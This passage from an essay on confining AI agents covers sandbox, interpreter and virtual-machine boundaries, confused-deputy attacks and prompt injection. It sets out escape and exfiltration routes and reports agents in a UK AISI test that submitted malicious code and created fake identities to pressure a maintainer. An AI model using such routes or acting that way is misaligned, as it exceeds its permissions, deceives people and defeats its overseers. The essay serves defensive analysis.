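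Zhang and colleagues found only one interpreter bug among their 311, a mistake in passing parameters. This is limited evidence in favor of interpreters, because WAMR was the only one of the three runtimes with an interpreter, and it accounted for just 38 of the bugs. The study also doesn't establish how many people used the interpreter, and people rarely report bugs in code they don't run.

Using an interpreter would not have removed all of April's flaws either. Five of the 11 were in code that passes data between modules or manages their memory, and an interpreter needs such code too. Monty interprets its bytecode, yet someone escaped from an early version in April.

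Interpreted programs run more slowly than compiled ones. To add two numbers, an interpreter has to fetch the instruction, decode it, jump to the right routine, find the numbers and store the result. Compiled code can often do the same addition with one machine instruction. Suppose interpretation makes a program ten times slower. An invoice program that needs one millisecond of computation would then take ten, which nobody would notice when the model itself takes several seconds to respond. But a ten-second analysis of a large spreadsheet would take 100 seconds, and a developer would probably want to go back to a compiler.

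An agent that mostly calls tools can therefore do without compilation. A harness could also interpret by default and compile only the programs that run too long, but an attacker could write such a program to trigger compilation.

### Leaks through the processor

Spectre, which researchers made public in 2018, is a way for programs to learn data they cannot read directly. Modern processors often predict the result of a check, continue before it finishes, and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. Suppose a guest with 65,536 bytes of memory tries to read address 70,000. The runtime's check will block the read, but the processor may already have started it. The processor discards the value, but the read can change what is in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can sometimes detect that change through careful timing and learn something about the value.

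This problem lies below any interpreter or compiler. The check gives the right answer and the program's official results are correct, but information leaks through timing, which the definition of a bytecode normally leaves out. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Using an interpreter doesn't remove it, because the interpreter's own checks run on the same processor, though it may make precise timing harder.

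There are several defences, each with a cost:

- The runtime can add instructions that replace a forbidden address with a harmless one even while the processor is guessing. This adds work to memory accesses, so programs that use memory heavily slow down most.
- The host can keep secrets in another process or on another computer. Each guest then takes more memory to run, and calls between guest and host take longer.
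- The host can withhold accurate clocks. Programs that need to measure time stop working properly, and a determined attacker may find another way to measure it.

The invoice program reads little memory and makes few calls, so the first two would barely slow it. Spectre only reveals data, so a guest that learned the bank password this way would still need a way to use it or send it out.

### Budgets for time, memory and host calls

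A runtime can stop an endless loop with an instruction budget. It gives the guest program a number of units, subtracts some for each instruction, and stops the program when none are left. Unlike a time limit, the budget stops the program at the same point on fast and slow computers. Memory is easier to cap because the guest can only get more through the runtime.

Host calls are harder to limit because one instruction can trigger a lot of work. For example, a guest limited to a million instructions can run a ten-instruction loop 100,000 times. If each pass asks the host to read one megabyte from a disk, the host reads 100 gigabytes while the guest stays within its limit.

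*Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither Wasmtime nor Wasmer effectively limited how much of the host's resources a guest could consume through file and network calls, although both carefully checked which files it could open. In experiments, one guest could slow down the whole computer and the other guests on it. In some respects the limits were weaker than those of Docker containers, which can use the Linux kernel's resource controls.

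Wasmtime has a separate budget for work done in host calls. OffSeq lists a low-severity flaw from 4 December in which certain requests didn't count against the budget, so a guest could stall the host. Such a budget has to count every kind of request, including those that seem to require no work.

Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, examined whether models would write programs that use up processor time, memory or disk space. The benchmark has 1,260 prompts. Sixty ask for a demanding task directly, and the other 1,200 combine 60 tasks with 20 innocent-sounding pretexts, such as calibrating a server. Chua sent them to seven models from OpenAI and Google that could run code on their providers' computers. GPT-4.1 sorted the outcomes, although it was also one of the models under test. These are the three most relevant outcomes:

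| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |

In the remaining cases, the models suggested something safer, asked a question or wrote code that failed to complete the task. o4-mini refused most often and also completed the most tasks. The low refusal rates are good evidence that a host should not rely on the model to protect its resources.

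The benchmark is much weaker evidence about the interpreters, because none of its prompts asked for an escape. Chua also kept the tasks within the usual limits of such services, so a completed task may have done no harm. A task that runs out of time may even be a success for the defence, since Google stops programs after 30 seconds.

Chua concludes that pretexts substantially weaken the models' defences. Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it refused none of the 60 direct requests and so had no defence there for a pretext to weaken. It completed 25% of the direct tasks and 16% of the disguised ones, though more of the disguised ones ran out of time. All seven models are well behind current ones, which write better programs and may refuse at different rates, but the case for limits in the runtime doesn't depend on those rates.

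### Whether an interpreter is enough

Pydantic argues that many agents don't need a full sandbox. A sandbox usually starts with a complete operating system and then removes access to the network, files and system calls. The restrictions needed differ between operating systems, and each one is a chance to make a mistake. Pydantic's Monty starts with no access. It also needs no outside service, which matters to companies whose security teams object to sending code elsewhere.

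This is a good argument about permissions, but it doesn't show that the interpreter enforces them correctly. Pydantic acknowledged this in a blog post about Monty, writing that nobody seemed to have broken out yet, "but real hardness comes with time and stress". The escape in April came after that post. Since Monty moved to a separate process, the operating system has provided a second boundary, even in the ordinary setup.

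Anthropic relies on older and larger boundaries. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different one for each of three products:

| Product | Boundary | What the agent's code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A container on Anthropic's servers, run by gVisor, which handles most requests to the operating system itself | Temporary files that disappear after the session |
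| Claude Code | The operating system's own restrictions, on the user's computer | Files it may read, a project folder it may change, and no network by default |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine with its own kernel, on the user's computer | The folders that the user has shared |

None of these is a bytecode machine, because the agents need to run shells, compilers and third-party packages. The choice also depends on the user. Most Claude Code users are programmers who can judge a shell command when the agent asks for an exception. Cowork is for office workers, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that does not depend on their judgement.

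Anthropic reports that the standard components held, while parts it wrote itself failed, including a filter that decided which network requests could leave Cowork's virtual machine. In Claude Code, three reported flaws let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it, because the program read the project's settings too early. The fix was to wait for the user's answer before reading them. These flaws were outside the sandbox, in a code path that the trust check didn't cover.

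Anthropic concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". This counts against a new interpreter such as Monty, which attackers have studied far less than gVisor, and equally against the host functions that every developer writes, whatever encloses them. Pydantic could reply that size also matters, since a small interpreter with two host functions gives an attacker less to work with than a whole operating system. Both arguments are reasonable, and no published test compares the two approaches against the same attackers.

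Larger boundaries create their own problems. Cowork originally ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside, so that only the code the agent executes runs in the virtual machine. It also moved out the tools that users install on their own computers, which now run without a virtual machine. Companies also found that their security software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation also blocks access from outside.

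Hardware boundaries can also fail. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents built on a model with strong hacking skills escaped conventional virtual machines. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that many microVMs depend on.

With two boundaries, an attacker needs a flaw in each. If each had a 1 in 50 chance of a usable flaw, and the two were independent, the chance of getting through both would be 1 in 2,500. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since an agent skilled enough to break one is more likely to break the other, and both may run on the same processor. But an interpreter and a virtual machine share little code, so the second boundary should still help considerably. It would also add little delay for the invoice agent,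 because I/O with the bank and the model takes far longer than starting a prepared microVM.

The damage from an escape also depends on what the escaped program can access. Monty's worker process starts without the host's passwords, and Cowork's virtual machine never receives the user's stored credentials. If `pay` runs in another process that holds the bank password and checks every payment, a program that breaks out of the interpreter still has to get past those checks.

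## Cases where the boundary held and harm still got through

A program can do serious damage without escaping its confinement. Around 1977, a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, overwrote the company's billing file even though the operating system had applied its rules correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls this a "nearly true story", with some inessential details changed.

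### The compiler and the billing file

Anyone could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on the use of language features and saved them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write any file in that directory, which also contained the billing file.

One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user could not have opened that file directly, but the compiler was allowed to write to it, so the operating system opened it at the compiler's request and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

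Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could block output outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block debugging output to the compiler's directory, but some people had legitimate access to files there. If it blocked writes only to the billing file, someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

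The engineers then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. Some other applications needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. Capabilities solve this because the compiler would hold one for the statistics file and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one. WASI's file handles, described earlier, work in much the same way.

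Hardy also reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had developed a capability system, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the argument about the compiler doesn't depend on it.

### What capabilities leave open

Capabilities work well for the compiler because separate parts of its code write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can give each part the capability it needs. A model that chooses its own actions has no such separation, because the user's request and a stranger's email are both text in its prompt.

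Suppose the user gives the invoice agent a capability to pay any of eight suppliers. A stranger's email claims that supplier 5 is owed 144 euros, and the agent pays. The stranger supplied only text, and the agent used a capability the user had meant it to use.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with requests such as "read my emails and perform the TODOs". It may be hard to tell whose authority an instruction carries once it has passed through an email or the agent's memory. The paper suggests that tools could record where instructions came from, which would extend the label tracking described earlier to stored text.

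### Files that trusted programs act on

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Their sandboxes are generally meant to let an agent change the project folder while protecting the rest of the computer. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent rarely had to break the sandbox. Instead, it wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed its instructions.

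Programmers' tools routinely act on project files. For example, an editor reads a project's settings when someone opens the project, and those settings can include commands. An agent could write such a file because of a prompt injection in the project's documentation or in a bug report.

| Class of failure | Findings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Programs outside the sandbox ran or obeyed files from the project folder | 3 in Cursor, 1 in Antigravity | Cursor's repaired. Google rated its own as hard to exploit |
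| A background service with wide powers took requests from the agent | 1, affecting Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Repaired |
| The tool approved a command by its name, without considering what its arguments could make it do | 1 in Codex | Repaired, and the finders received a bounty |
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers | 1 in Antigravity | Google rated it as hard to exploit |

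The last case is better described as an incomplete boundary than as one that held. In the others, the restrictions on the agent's own process mostly worked but didn't cover the programs that acted for it.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either Antigravity finding, on the grounds that a developer would first have to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar, which replies that developers take this risk every day, sells a product that monitors such handovers between programs and so has an interest in treating them as serious. But OpenAI treated the Codex finding as a high-severity bug, which supports Pillar's view at least in that case.

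A narrower host call would help when an agent only has to deliver a result. The harness could offer `save_report`, which stores plain text where no other program looks for commands. This is much harder for a coding agent, because people and programs are supposed to run what it writes. A `write_file` call that refused known settings files would depend on a complete list of them, and new tools keep adding more. Cohen and colleagues recommend running the outside programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. This doesn't require a list, but some of those programs may stop working without their previous access.

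The same problem could affect the old p-System setup, in which the guest proposes payments by writing to a disk. If a banking program outside the virtual machine makes every payment proposed on that disk, writing to the disk has the same effect as an unchecked `pay` call.

### An approved server that passed data on

Vercel Sandbox runs code in isolated environments, and developers can restrict its network access to approved domains. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation says that untrusted code can then handle user data "without a risk of it getting exfiltrated".

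In October 2026 the security startup AIR showed that data could leave a sandbox even though the firewall blocked direct connections to unapproved servers. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sandboxed code contacted only an approved server, but a specially made digital certificate caused that server to contact another one, which an attacker controlled. The second request carried the data out. The approved server was a confused deputy because it could connect to places that the sandboxed code could not.

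AIR's chief technology officer said that Vercel asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this is only AIR's account. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

Vercel's documentation already described some related limits. For an ordinary approved domain, the firewall checks the name the code gives when it opens an encrypted connection but doesn't decrypt what follows, so it can't control what the server does with a request. The same page warns that access to an approved domain can let data out unless the developer also restricts the permissions attached to it.

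Narrower access would have mattered a great deal here. Vercel's strictest setting blocks all outgoing traffic, including domain name lookups. A developer can download the necessary data, switch to this setting, and then start the untrusted program. If the program needs live information, the host can fetch it through a call such as `find_payee`. A guest that never opens a connection cannot send a certificate, though `find_payee` still has to check the names it receives.

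Vercel can also keep passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox and add them to outgoing requests. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that malicious code could otherwise copy a token and use it long after the sandbox has stopped. This setting would have kept the tokens from leaving through AIR's route, but not the user's invoices.

### Acceptable calls that leak together

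Harm can also come from two calls that are each acceptable on their own. In a case from Adam and colleagues at Brown University, a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one. Later, the user asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for a cloud service, so the agent publishes the key too. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 do this while following the user's requests, with no attacker involved.

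They propose a defence in three steps:

1. An automatic analysis of each tool's code lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network.
2. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each effect, and the analysis checks that none is missing.
3. The user's software sends a policy with every call, and the sandboxes enforce it.

A prototype was tested on the scenario with the key and two others. In the second, the agent guessed the wrong directory and created a file there. In the third, a tool for writing files also sent usage statistics to an outside server, though its description didn't mention this. Each scenario had a harmless version and a harmful one.

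| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The sandbox with fixed rules let the agent publish the key because it permitted network access and had no information about the file's contents. The full system could hide that one file during the second call and still let the agent publish the rest of the project.

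The perfect score is only weak evidence that the system would work in practice. The researchers tested just six cases, which they designed themselves and replayed from recorded sessions. They also assumed that a correct policy would be available for every call. A person or another program would still have to notice that the file contains a key.

Narrowing each call separately would not have been enough, because a `copy_file` call limited to the user's own projects and a `publish` call limited to the user's own account would still leak the key when used together. The host has to record the first call and take it into account when checking the second, as Schneider's monitor does when it forbids sending after a file has been read. A late refusal can also leave a task half finished because, as Adam and colleagues note, the effects of earlier steps remain in place.

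### Tools that return too much

These cases show that such failures happen, since one working example is enough to prove that. We can't tell from them how often, because a security company searches for failures and publishes the ones it finds, which gives no total number of attempts to compare them with.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a rate by testing a sample of 100 popular code repositories that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. Its program, SandScope, plants recognisable strings in files, tool-call arguments and environment variables, then calls the tools and searches for those strings in the output that a model would read. It can recognise a few simple encodings of the strings, but not a secret that a tool has encrypted or summarised.

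| Stage | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Selected | 100 |
| Available for a test run | 91 |
| Completed a basic scan | 35 |
| Ran again with more varied calls | 33 |
| Returned planted data to the model | 12 |

The 12 repositories are 36% of those that ran again, but this is not the share of tools with a security flaw. In one repository, a tool for inspecting the environment returned a planted secret, which would be serious with a real password. In another, the server only repeated part of the request in an error message. The 12 include both kinds, and Tan and colleagues say that their findings are not verified vulnerabilities. SandScope may also have missed leaks, because it avoided tools that might delete or change something and did not try tasks that needed a real account. Most of the repositories that dropped out failed to build or start, and those might behave differently.

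A secret that reaches the model can easily go further, because the model may include it in a later call. SandScope collected descriptions of 1,127 tools from 71 repositories, and 886 of the tools declared a sensitive ability, such as using the network or reading files.

SandScope can run a tool under WebAssembly with WASI, where the tool can use only chosen environment variables and one directory. Half of the 30 small programs in a preliminary test ran this way, but the real servers mostly ran as ordinary programs. The study therefore doesn't show that data crossed a WebAssembly boundary in real tools. Data could still cross one, though, because a tool's answer to the model is a permitted output. The host can withhold passwords that a tool doesn't need and add the ones it does need to outgoing requests itself, as Turn does.

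In four of the 33 repositories, the study also found signs of network activity that the tools' descriptions had not indicated, which is a reason not to rely on descriptions. In one case, a desktop settings tool tried to contact an outside server, and the monitor blocked it. A WebAssembly guest without a network import could not have made the attempt.

### A test with the internet switched on

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measures what AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. It therefore tests them with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test.

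AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the test with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The project did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm.

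The agents did not need to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access and no technical control confined them to the test's intended targets. AISI acknowledges that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also considered it severe overreach. These explanations can both be right, since the open connection made the attack possible but the model did not have to use it that way.

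AISI could have prevented these actions by connecting the agents to a closed network that contained only the test's machines, although it might then have learned less about how the agents behave with real access. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI has changed its evaluation protocols since the incident.

A list of approved websites would have been less effective if it had included the site that hosted the project, because reading code, creating an account and submitting a change can all be ordinary requests to the same site. These actions are easy to separate at the level of host calls, where a harness could supply `read_project` and leave out `create_account` and `submit_change`.

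Bot Mutiny reports that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, and that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. But all the runs used the same cyber challenge under permissive conditions, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents do this in ordinary work.

### When a person carries out the action

The project's maintainer still had to approve the malicious code. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer. The agent was trying to get a person to use a power it didn't have. The attempt failed, so the case shows that an agent may try this, but not that it works.

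The invoice agent could cause harm in the same way even if the harness removed `pay`. Suppose a stranger's email claims that City Electric has a new account. The agent believes it and tells the user, "City Electric has changed banks. Please send the 144 euros to this account by Friday." The user opens their own banking app and pays. The interpreter works correctly, and its log contains no payment.

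Asking the user to approve each action has a similar weakness. Adam and colleagues point out that permission prompts depend on the user being able to tell what a command will do. Claude Code's users also seem to have tired of the prompts.

A host can make such approvals more reliable by controlling what the user sees. The agent could submit only a supplier's number and an amount, and the host could display the account from its own records, along with whether the user has paid it before. None of the agent's wording would appear next to the approval button. This gives the agent less opportunity to persuade the user, but the user also loses the agent's explanation, which they may need to judge an unusual bill.

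Restricting host calls can't stop an agent that gives advice from misleading the user, because the text is what the user wants. Even limiting the answer to one bit doesn't help if the agent wrongly answers "yes" to "Is this bill genuine?" The user can check, for instance by calling City Electric at a number from an old bill, but that takes several minutes, so most people would probably do it only for large amounts.
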